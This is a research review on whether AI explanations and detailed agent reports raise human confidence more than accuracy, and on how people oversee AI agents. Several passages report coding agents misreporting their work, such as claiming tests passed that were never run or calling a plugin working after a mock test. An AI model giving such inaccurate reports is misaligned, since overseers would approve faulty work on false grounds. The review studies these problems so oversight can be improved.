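*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a staged design like Oskamp's. Twenty-seven master's students did visual puzzles, picking the missing panel of a pattern from eight choices. They first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heat map showing which parts of the image most affected the system's answer. Students earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

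| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, which is Oskamp's result on a small scale. The confidence measures are ratings, so we can't tell from them whether the students ended up overconfident.

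As in Oskamp's study, some of the rise may have come from answering repeatedly. Confidence didn't rise between the first two ratings, but many students had just learned that the AI disagreed with them, which may have hidden an effect of repetition.

Many of the explanations supported a wrong answer. The researchers told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but the researchers had chosen hard puzzles. Their percentages imply that the AI was right 108 times and wrong 98 times in the 206 trials they analysed further. When the AI was wrong, the explanation left the students' accuracy unchanged at 33.7%. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of three answers. The students seem to have learned almost nothing from the explanations, whether the AI was right or wrong.

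A second experiment avoided repeated questions by giving 100 other students different kinds of help. Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and those with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the form of help. Adding explanations to the AI's answer again did not measurably improve accuracy.

### Added truth and added persuasion

The AI experiments are limited in what they can show about information and confidence, mainly because an explanation for a wrong answer to a logic puzzle has to contain a false statement or a bad inference, whereas Oskamp and Slovic gave their judges only true facts. A student who believes a faulty explanation has trusted a bad argument. A remedy for that problem, such as more reliable AI, might do nothing for a psychologist who overrates good evidence, becoming too sure of her conclusions after reading an accurate life history.

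Researchers have a good reason to include wrong answers from the AI. If the AI were always right, people who followed it blindly would score perfectly, and researchers couldn't tell them apart from people who had checked. But this means most experiments mix explanations that add true information with explanations that make wrong answers more persuasive, in proportions the researchers chose.

A reader who can't tell which she is getting should ask how much more often a convincing explanation comes with a right answer than with a wrong one:

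$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right answer})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong answer})}.$$

Suppose an AI system is right 60% of the time on questions with two options, so the odds that its answer is right are 1.5 to 1. A reader finds its explanations convincing for 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should multiply the odds by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, which raises her confidence in the AI's answer only to 64%. An unconvincing one should multiply them by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, which lowers her confidence to 38%, so she should pick the other option. Doing this raises her accuracy from 60% to 64%.

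If a user found explanations for right and wrong answers equally convincing, they should not affect her confidence. In practice, she sees only one explanation per question and seldom learns how persuasively the system could have argued for another answer. Tversky and Griffin's students neglected the alternatives when judging coins, and people who do the same with explanations will gain too much confidence from a good argument.

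### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the length of an explanation alone makes people trust an answer. In their main experiments, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from trivia quizzes and from multiple-choice tests in subjects such as physics and history.

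For 179 of these people, the researchers varied both the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a degree of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

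Long explanations didn't help people tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this discrimination as how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 57% when people saw no reasoning and 54% when they saw a long explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

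People here were judging the AI's answers rather than their own, and those answers were the same however long the explanation was. Longer explanations therefore couldn't raise accuracy, but they could have improved discrimination, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers after seeing the AI's. Their answers matched the AI's 82% of the time and were about as accurate. Few people knew enough to do better, since many of the questions were at university level or above.

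Steyvers and colleagues chose many hard questions, which exaggerates how much people overrate AI in general. The model in the trivia experiment was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 questions but on only 63% of the 336 they used. Their choice of questions doesn't affect the finding about length, because they showed each question with explanations of every length.

Short statements of a model's uncertainty helped people judge its answers more than long explanations did. Steyvers and colleagues looked at the judgments people made when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with an answer the model gave a low probability. Discrimination was between 65% and 69% for these judgments, compared with 59% to 60% for the models' ordinary explanations, and calibration improved too.

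### Labels for news articles

In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), people's confidence rose by almost the same amount after they saw an AI's label and explanation, whether or not the label matched the reference label. The 124 participants labelled short extracts from news articles as left, centre or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a language model's label, with either a one-sentence explanation or three bullet points, and labelled the same extract again. Their mean confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, with a rise of 0.46 when the AI's label matched the reference label and 0.45 when it didn't.

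People's labels matched the reference in 173 of 372 cases both before and after they saw the AI's view. They changed 51 labels, of which 19 became matches, 19 stopped being matches, and 13 went from one mismatch to another. Oskamp's judges also changed many answers for almost no net gain, but here the cause is clear. Seeing the AI's view raised people's match rate from 68% to 76% when the AI agreed with the reference, and lowered it from 26% to 18% when the AI disagreed.

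Detailed explanations led people to change more labels than brief ones did (37 of 186, compared with 14 of 186), but they didn't raise confidence any further.

Each reference label is a rating of the publisher's general leaning, not of the article itself, so a fair reader of a 77-word extract could dispute it. Two trained researchers who labelled the articles matched these ratings 90% and 82% of the time, so the ratings aren't arbitrary, but "accuracy" here means only agreement with them. Since everyone saw an AI label, there is no way to separate its effect from that of answering twice, which may account for some of the rise in confidence.

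### When people can check the explanation

Cohen and colleagues got the opposite result when they moved from visual puzzles to questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They gave 80 students ten questions each, with AI answers that were right on six and wrong on four. Each student saw one kind of help:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
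|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%. Only those who read the AI's explanations scored higher, because they followed it more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Persuasion alone could explain why they followed it more often, but not why they overruled it more often. Even so, these students missed more than half of the AI's errors.

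One likely reason for the difference is that students can compare a verbal explanation directly with a verbal argument. To check a written explanation of a visual pattern, they must first turn the words back into shapes. The researchers had also asked the model for a sentence or two on every answer option, which may have made the alternatives easier to compare. But the two experiments used different AI models, so the task may not explain the difference.

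The study did not ask students how confident they were in their LSAT answers, so although accuracy rose by 24 points, we don't know whether confidence rose by more. Students rated their trust in the AI's help highly, at 4.45 out of 5 with AI explanations and 3.80 with expert ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of explanations on confidence. The study gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI verdict, which was right for half the claims, and could open two documents the AI had based it on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage. Participants then chose between using the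 verdict and doing more research.

Confidence, trust in the AI and use of its verdicts were about the same in all three groups. Overall, people accepted 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. They relied mainly on the documents, and only three people never opened one. The explanations replaced some of this reading, as 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the other groups.

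Having the evidence one click away may have kept the explanations from inflating confidence. But all three groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. It was also designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed one as small as the rise in the puzzle experiment.

### When people can check but don't

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) separates true and false material most clearly. The researchers asked 917 people in Britain and America nine questions about short online videos, for example on the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. One group had only the videos. A second could also ask an AI assistant that gave correct answers. A third had an assistant that answered correctly in the first two rounds but, without warning, gave plausible false answers in the final round.

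Anyone could check an answer by watching a video that lasted at most a few minutes, but people with an assistant often skipped the relevant part. Among people who skipped it, the correct assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points compared with having no assistant, while the false assistant lowered accuracy to about 20%. The false assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points among people who had watched the relevant part.

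Confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. It barely changed when true answers from the assistant made people much more accurate, or when false ones made them much less accurate. This wasn't specific to AI. Without an assistant, people who skipped the relevant part of a long video got about 50% right instead of 86%, but were only slightly less confident.

People already rated their confidence near the top of the scale, which left little room for it to rise, so the study may have missed an increase. There was a hint of one for the longer videos, where access to either assistant offset a drop in confidence. People also chose whether to watch, so those who watched may have differed in other ways from those who skipped.

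People had come to trust the false assistant after two rounds of correct answers, so relying on it in the third was an understandable mistake. The share of answers that people reached by asking the AI and then checking the video was about 8% to 10% when the assistant was reliable and about 14% to 16% when it wasn't, so a few people did notice that something was wrong.

### Evidence without the AI's conclusions

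One way to avoid persuasion is to show people only the material the AI found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with paid raters who judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. A second AI system searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Of ten groups of about 72 raters, one worked without the system and the others saw different parts of its output. All raters could do their own research online.

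The main results concern 280 sentences on which the system was unsure and did worse than people. Raters without help got 69.3% right, and raters who saw only search results and quotations got 73.3%. No other form of help produced a reliable gain.

Dividing the sentences by whether the system's verdict was right shows why. On sentences it got right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On those it got wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, so the quotations did no harm. Adding the system's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the verdict was right, but lowered it below the unaided group's when the verdict was wrong. The quotations were copied word for word from real pages, whereas the reasoning for a wrong verdict led raters to the wrong conclusion.

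The benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more practiced raters, whose unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the complete output, including the system's confidence, made raters less accurate than those who worked alone.

Jain and colleagues measured raters' decisions but not their confidence. An earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), suggests that evidence alone may not limit confidence. People who read retrieved passages were more confident than people who read only an AI's explanation, whether their judgments were right or wrong. On wrong judgments, confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Evidence may therefore protect people from being persuaded into errors but still make them too confident in the errors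 they do make.

### Advice that leaves something out

Advice can also be correct but incomplete. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first of two experiments, 200 people could ask for an AI-written plan from which the researchers had removed one key step. Those who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often did not notice the missing step.

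In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice. The advice raised people's confidence both in the AI and in their own planning. Some of this added confidence may have been justified, since a more detailed plan can be a better one, and a dinner party plan can't be scored as right or wrong. But a long list of sensible steps doesn't show a reader that another step is missing.

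### Sorting the results

| What people received | Was it true? | Could they check it? | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | Nearly half supported wrong answers | With difficulty | Rose | Flat |
| Longer explanations (Steyvers and colleagues) | Many supported wrong answers | Hardly | Rose | Fixed by the design |
| News labels with explanations (Wang and colleagues) | No settled truth | Only against the extract | Rose | Flat |
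| Explanations of LSAT questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 40% supported wrong answers | Yes, against the question | Not measured | Rose |
| Explanations of fact-checks (Warren and colleagues) | Half supported wrong verdicts | Yes, against documents | No effect found | No effect on use of verdicts |
| False answers about videos (Møller and colleagues) | No | Yes, by watching | About the same | Fell |
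| Correct answers about videos (Møller and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by watching | About the same | Rose |
| Quotations from the web (Jain and colleagues) | Genuine, but could mislead | Yes, online | Not measured | Rose, then no gain after practice |
| Event plans (Colombatto and colleagues) | Yes, but incomplete | Only by spotting a gap | Rose | Not measured, but users missed a step |

Explanations raised confidence without accuracy mainly where people had little else to check the explanation against. This fits the idea that checking limits the effect, but the experiments also differ in their tasks, AI models and confidence scales. No experiment in the table gave one group a way to check the explanations but not another. Most of the models are also much less capable than today's. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so fewer of their explanations support a wrong answer, but people may find the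 remaining mistakes harder to spot.

The test of the correct video assistant was the only one that gave people true and sufficient material and measured both their confidence and their accuracy. Accuracy rose far more than confidence, the reverse of Oskamp's result. But the assistant gave people the answers, whereas Oskamp's judges had to infer them from facts about Kidd. Accurate facts that leave the reader to draw the conclusion, such as an AI agent's execution trace, are more like Kidd's life history than like a correct answer about a video.

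## Would rich, accurate reports make overseers of AI agents approve too readily?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files, running commands or browsing websites. An overseer is a person who must then approve the work, reject it or escalate it for closer review. The studies of experts suggest a reason to worry about overseers who receive very full reports:

1. Overseers judge an agent's work mainly from reports about it.
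2. More true detail in a report raises their confidence more than their accuracy.
3. They approve when they feel confident enough.
4. They will therefore approve some work that they should have escalated.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. And even an overseer who is clearly overconfident may make the same decisions as a well-calibrated one.

### When overconfidence changes a decision

Suppose that approving good work gains 1, approving bad work loses 9, and escalating neither gains nor loses anything. If the work has a probability $p$ of being good, approving it has an expected value of

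$$p - 9(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 90%. This is the approval threshold, the probability of a good outcome above which approving is better than withholding approval. If a good approval gains $G$ and a bad one loses $L$, the threshold is $L/(G+L)$.

Suppose an overseer thinks a piece of work is good, and he is right in 80% of the cases where he thinks so. The table shows what he does after reading a short report and after reading each of two kinds of long report.

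| Report | Accuracy | Confidence | Decision | Expected result per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 82% | Escalate | 0 |
| Long, accuracy unchanged | 80% | 93% | Approve | −1.0 |
| Long, accuracy improved | 92% | 93% | Approve | +0.2 |

If the long report leaves the overseer's accuracy at 80%, then in 100 approvals he gains 80 from the good work and loses 180 from the bad. If it raises his accuracy to 92%, he gains 92 and loses 72, so he is right to approve.

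An overseer who is 80% accurate but 93% confident makes the wrong decision only if the threshold lies between those two figures. That happens when a bad approval loses between 4 and about 13 times what a good one gains. If it loses 3 times as much, the threshold is 75%, and he rightly approves after either report. At 20 times, the threshold is about 95%, and he escalates after either.

Many of the things agents do may have low thresholds because they are easy to undo. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. Only 0.3% of the agents' 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. (A reversible mistake can still be expensive if nobody notices it for a month.)

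A long report can also help an overseer who is too cautious. If he is right 95% of the time but only 85% confident, he escalates work when approving it would have gained 0.5 per case on average. A report that raised his confidence to 95% would improve his decisions even if he learned nothing from it. The Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, so overseers may not all start out overconfident.

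### What overseers read now

Overseers rely heavily on reports, but the usual report is neither rich nor reliably accurate. A coding agent typically ends a session with a summary of its work. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the agent took a median of 59 actions and its summary made a median of four claims. The average summary referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the summary could reconstruct about a fifth of the record.

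Summaries were almost as sparse when the developer kept the agent's code as when the developer later changed it, so a sparse summary did not indicate a problem with the code. Some summaries were also false. In one, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap.

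For now, false or missing information is probably a bigger danger to overseers than too much true information. An overseer who believes that untested code has passed its tests needs a more truthful report, and probably a longer one. The worry about rich, accurate reports is that overseers might still approve too readily after developers had fixed these problems, for instance by building reports from the automatic log of an agent's actions instead of from the agent's own account.

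### A display that raised confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether more help with reading a record makes people overconfident. The paper covers three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code for its user. The agent leaves an execution trace, a step-by-step record of its actions, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

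In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task were wrong. In six cases the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate, which only three people noticed. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

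Participants in the second study judged finished work using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary came with different tasks.

Many of those who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that he or she "could follow a similar process". But a reasonable process is weak evidence of a right answer if the agent follows much the same process when it is wrong.

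The third study compared the original trace with a new display that added the checklist, a short summary, highlights on the relevant text and screenshots, and links between them. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with each display, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

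| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Mean confidence, all judgments | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants accepted the same number of wrong answers with both displays, but they were more confident in them with the new one. With the original trace, they were on average 1.4 points more confident in the right answers they accepted than in the wrong ones. This difference vanished with the new display, so a manager who double-checked only the hesitant approvals would have done little to find the mistaken ones. People who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display.

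A study of twelve people is too small to settle the question. The estimate of the overall change in confidence is so imprecise that confidence may have fallen. The rise in confidence when people accepted wrong answers is only just distinguishable from chance, and that calculation treats the 22 judgments as independent although they came from the same few people.

The new display also contained some false information, because the researchers ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's own trace indicated that the agent had met it, even if it hadn't. A row of green ticks, some of them false, may raise confidence when a longer list of facts would not. Participants had the full trace with both displays, so the study mostly tested a new way to organise and summarise the record rather than the effect of showing more of it.

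### Confident people who missed errors

Other studies confirm that reviewers of AI work can be confident and wrong, but they don't show that detail is the cause. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

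Participants handed over 43 of 71 defective programs without fixing the defect. For 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in the programs they didn't fix as in those they did (4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the session, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second).

Participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, so they weren't simply lazy. But in 23 cases these checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again, and a faulty program could easily pass them. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of these they failed to see what it meant. A check that finds no problem may make people more confident whether or not it could have found one.

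Everyone in this study received the same kind of output from the agent, so we can't tell from it why their confidence was high. A fuller account of the code might have made them more confident, or it might have made some of them realise what they hadn't tested.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by an AI model, and varied what the programmers read. Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true at a given point in a program. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. As in several of the experiments on AI explanations, people were worse at judging the incorrect material, which they most needed to catch.

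### A display that raised accuracy

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, found that people can learn more from a trace when it is presented better. Their system, VibeTrace, turns a coding agent's log into a diagram of its steps and marks the failed ones in red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about real sessions, five of them with the diagram and five with the ordinary log. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error lay or what had caused it. People got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

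If a better report raised overseers' accuracy by 19 points, their confidence would have to rise a great deal to leave them worse off. In the earlier example, a 12-point gain was enough to turn approval from a losing policy into a profitable one.

However, participants asked to find the cause of an error already knew there was one, whereas an overseer first has to suspect it. Red marks also help with steps that visibly failed, but the silent defects in the programming study involved no failed step. Yan and colleagues did not measure confidence or ask anyone to approve anything, so we don't know whether accuracy rose more than confidence did.

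The two redesigned displays had such different results partly because participants had different tasks. VibeTrace helped people understand what had happened in a session. Participants in the Magentic-UI study had to decide whether the final answer was right. That may depend on a web page the agent never opened, so a person can understand every step in the trace without knowing what is missing from it.

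### More approvals need not mean more bad approvals

Experiments on automated advisers, which recommend an action and show some of their reasoning, go back further and directly measure whether people accept the recommendation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, for each of 200 missions. An adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the students also saw how the adviser had calculated each vehicle's score.

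With the extra information, students accepted about 91% of the right recommendations instead of 86%. The share of wrong ones they rejected barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Almost all of the extra agreement was therefore with good advice, though Tatasciore and colleagues describe the result as a stronger bias towards agreeing with the adviser. Of the recommendations students accepted, about 90% were right without the extra information and 91% with it.

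More detail therefore made people approve more readily, but not too readily. If the argument about overseers held here, they would also have accepted more wrong advice, and they didn't.

The students could still have caught more of the bad advice by checking the extra display against the map. When the adviser was wrong, the display showed its faulty calculation, with a missing factor or an incorrect number. The students seem to have used the display to reassure themselves about good recommendations rather than to find faults in bad ones, perhaps because they had at most 25 seconds per mission.

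*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) compared a moderate amount of extra information with a larger amount in a related experiment with 142 students. The larger amount raised trust in the system from 2.14 to 2.57 out of 5 but did not reliably improve the students' choices. This looks like Oskamp's pattern, except that the students were rating the system and not their own judgment, and a person can trust a machine more without being surer of any particular decision.

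Other experiments give mixed evidence. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes studies in which people who saw more of a system's reasoning became better at both accepting its right proposals and rejecting its wrong ones. In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg's *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people steering a simulated ship followed an imperfect aid more often, and did better, if they had learned which facts it used.

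However, Wright, Chen and colleagues found in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (2016) that as people saw more of an agent's reasoning, their performance fell and their undue reliance on the agent rose. Their 2017 paper, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, which also examined eye movements, concluded that people who saw the most reasoning were probably overwhelmed by it. If so, people may approve bad work because they can't digest a long report, rather than because it has made them more confident.

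### Approval without confidence

Overseers may in any case approve for reasons that have little to do with confidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and suggests that this review can become habitual. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97% were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% too. But a person who clicks "yes" hundreds of times a week is unlikely to judge each request separately.

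People also approve work they have doubts about. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants noticed that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the purpose, and trusted it anyway. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when the stakes seemed low or when the system had done well before. Some knew they were doing this, and one called it "more of a discipline problem."

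A richer report would change little for such people, because they wouldn't read it or wouldn't act on it. The argument applies best to overseers who take each case seriously and have a real choice about whether to escalate. An organisation would also most want to give full reports to these overseers.

The studies also don't show that confidence drives approval, because participants decided first and rated their confidence afterwards. Some may have given a high rating to justify a decision they had already made. To show that it does, researchers would have to change people's confidence and see whether their approval decisions changed too.

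### How far overseers resemble handicappers

Unlike Slovic's handicappers, who could only read, an overseer can often test the work, open the original source or ask the agent what it left out. One of the defective programs in Dissanayake and colleagues' study added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen at once that the balance wasn't zero. A single test like this can be more useful than any amount of detail about how the agent wrote the program.

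A report on an agent's work may also contain one decisive fact, which a racing chart rarely does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start. The test took 19 milliseconds and used a mock client, a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to work with. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. A report saying only that the test had passed would have been true but would have misled an overseer. Mentioning the mock client would have given the overseer a reason to test the plugin with the real program.

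The handicappers knew which variables mattered most, but an overseer often can't tell in advance whether the important detail is in line 3 of a trace or line 300. If someone else shortens the report, they may cut that detail.

But a long record helps only if the overseer notices what is in it. Suppose 80 of every 100 pieces of work are good and 20 are bad, and the record shows the fault in 15 of the bad ones. The payoffs are the same as before, and the overseer approves any work in which he finds no fault.

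| Faults he notices | Bad work he approves | Share of approved work that is good | Result per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 5 | 94% | +35 |
| 5 of the 15 | 15 | 84% | −55 |

The careful reader is right to approve, because finding nothing wrong raises the chance that the work is good from 80% to 94%. For the reader who misses two-thirds of the visible faults, finding nothing wrong raises it only to 84%, and he should escalate. But if he believes he would have noticed any fault in the record, he will be 94% confident and will approve. He can make this mistake even if every statement in the report is true and relevant, because he treats finding nothing wrong as stronger evidence than it is.

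Longer records probably make this worse, because people notice a smaller share of the contents but may feel they have been more thorough. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some participants believed they had checked everything when they had missed important screenshots.

Overseers also have less control over their information than the handicappers, who chose their own variables, because an agent that writes its own report determines what goes into it. If it runs ten tests and reports only the eight that passed, the report is accurate but misleading. Summaries can also misdescribe events without any such selection in the agent's favour. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their summaries resembled the plan rather than what they had done.

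Feedback is the other main difference. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study learned after every mission whether they had been right. An overseer may learn of a bad approval only months later, or never, and may not find out whether work they escalated was fine.

Feedback, when it comes, seems to help people find errors, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the later tasks, up from 28% in the earlier ones, while their average confidence hardly changed. Some of this improvement may have come from practice. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a successful task came between the failure and the defect. Only six people were in the second situation, so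 this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, capable agents would be a particular problem for overseers, who will see long runs of success between failures.

### The experiment nobody has done

No published study appears to have varied only the amount of accurate information in a report on an agent's finished work and measured how often people approved the work. Tatasciore and colleagues came close, but the adviser in their study recommended a choice instead of reporting on completed work, and they measured trust rather than people's confidence in their own decisions. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) randomly assigned people to see no, brief or extensive reasoning from an AI system, but reasoning in support of a recommendation is quite different from a factual record of what an agent did.

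A direct test could use finished tasks, some of them faulty, with a short and a long report on each, both accurate. One group would read the short reports and another the long ones, so that nobody judged the same work twice. Participants would state the probability that the work was good, then approve or escalate it, with real money at stake and an approval threshold they understood. For some of the faulty tasks, the long report would include a fact that revealed the fault. For the rest, the extra material would only repeat what the short report implied. If the argument is right, people with long reports will approve more faulty work when the extra detail is redundant, though they might well approve less when it reveals the fault.

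Such a study would have to be much larger than those done so far. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted 46% of the wrong answers. Researchers would need nearly 400 judgments of faulty work in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 56%, and more if each person judged several tasks. The study of Magentic-UI had 24 such judgments for each display.

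## What keeps confidence in line with accuracy as information grows?

Nobody has tested how to keep overseers' confidence in line with their accuracy as they get more information, but psychologists have tried for decades to reduce overconfidence in other people. An hour of training roughly halved it among the tournament forecasters who worked alone. Most other remedies have done less, and one that sounds sensible usually made people more overconfident. Most of the studies tested students or online volunteers, who didn't receive additional information about a question as they went. The remedies that reduce overconfidence in general may not stop it from rising as people read more.

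### Looking for reasons to doubt

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident by looking for evidence that supports their answer and neglecting the rest. Their 73 volunteers answered general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten in the ordinary way. For ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option before choosing. Their overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, mostly because their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%.

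A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Each person chose an answer, then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without and with reasons | Calibration score without and with reasons (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One against | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
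| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Only writing reasons against produced a statistically significant improvement, and only in the calibration score. But the group that wrote one reason for and one against improved by the same 0.006, so the result doesn't show that only contrary reasons can help. The evidence is clearer that writing supporting reasons had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway.

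People also found it hard to produce reasons against their answer. Of the 66 who had to write them, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it. In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of the reasons for their answer and was almost unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. If people weigh the evidence in case files the same way, a longer file could make them more confident even when it contains as much evidence against their answer as for it.

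The benefit doesn't always appear. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, cite a forecasting study that didn't find it and mention an unknown number of unpublished failures.

Asking people what they didn't know worked better in *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015). In one study, 254 students answered eight hard questions with four options each. Overconfidence was 23.5 points among students given no prompt, 17.2 among those who wrote two reasons in favour of an option they had rejected, and 15.5 among those who wrote two pieces of missing information that would have helped them choose. In a further study of 250 adults, listing missing information cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. These adults always answered the unprompted questions first, so practice may explain some of the change.

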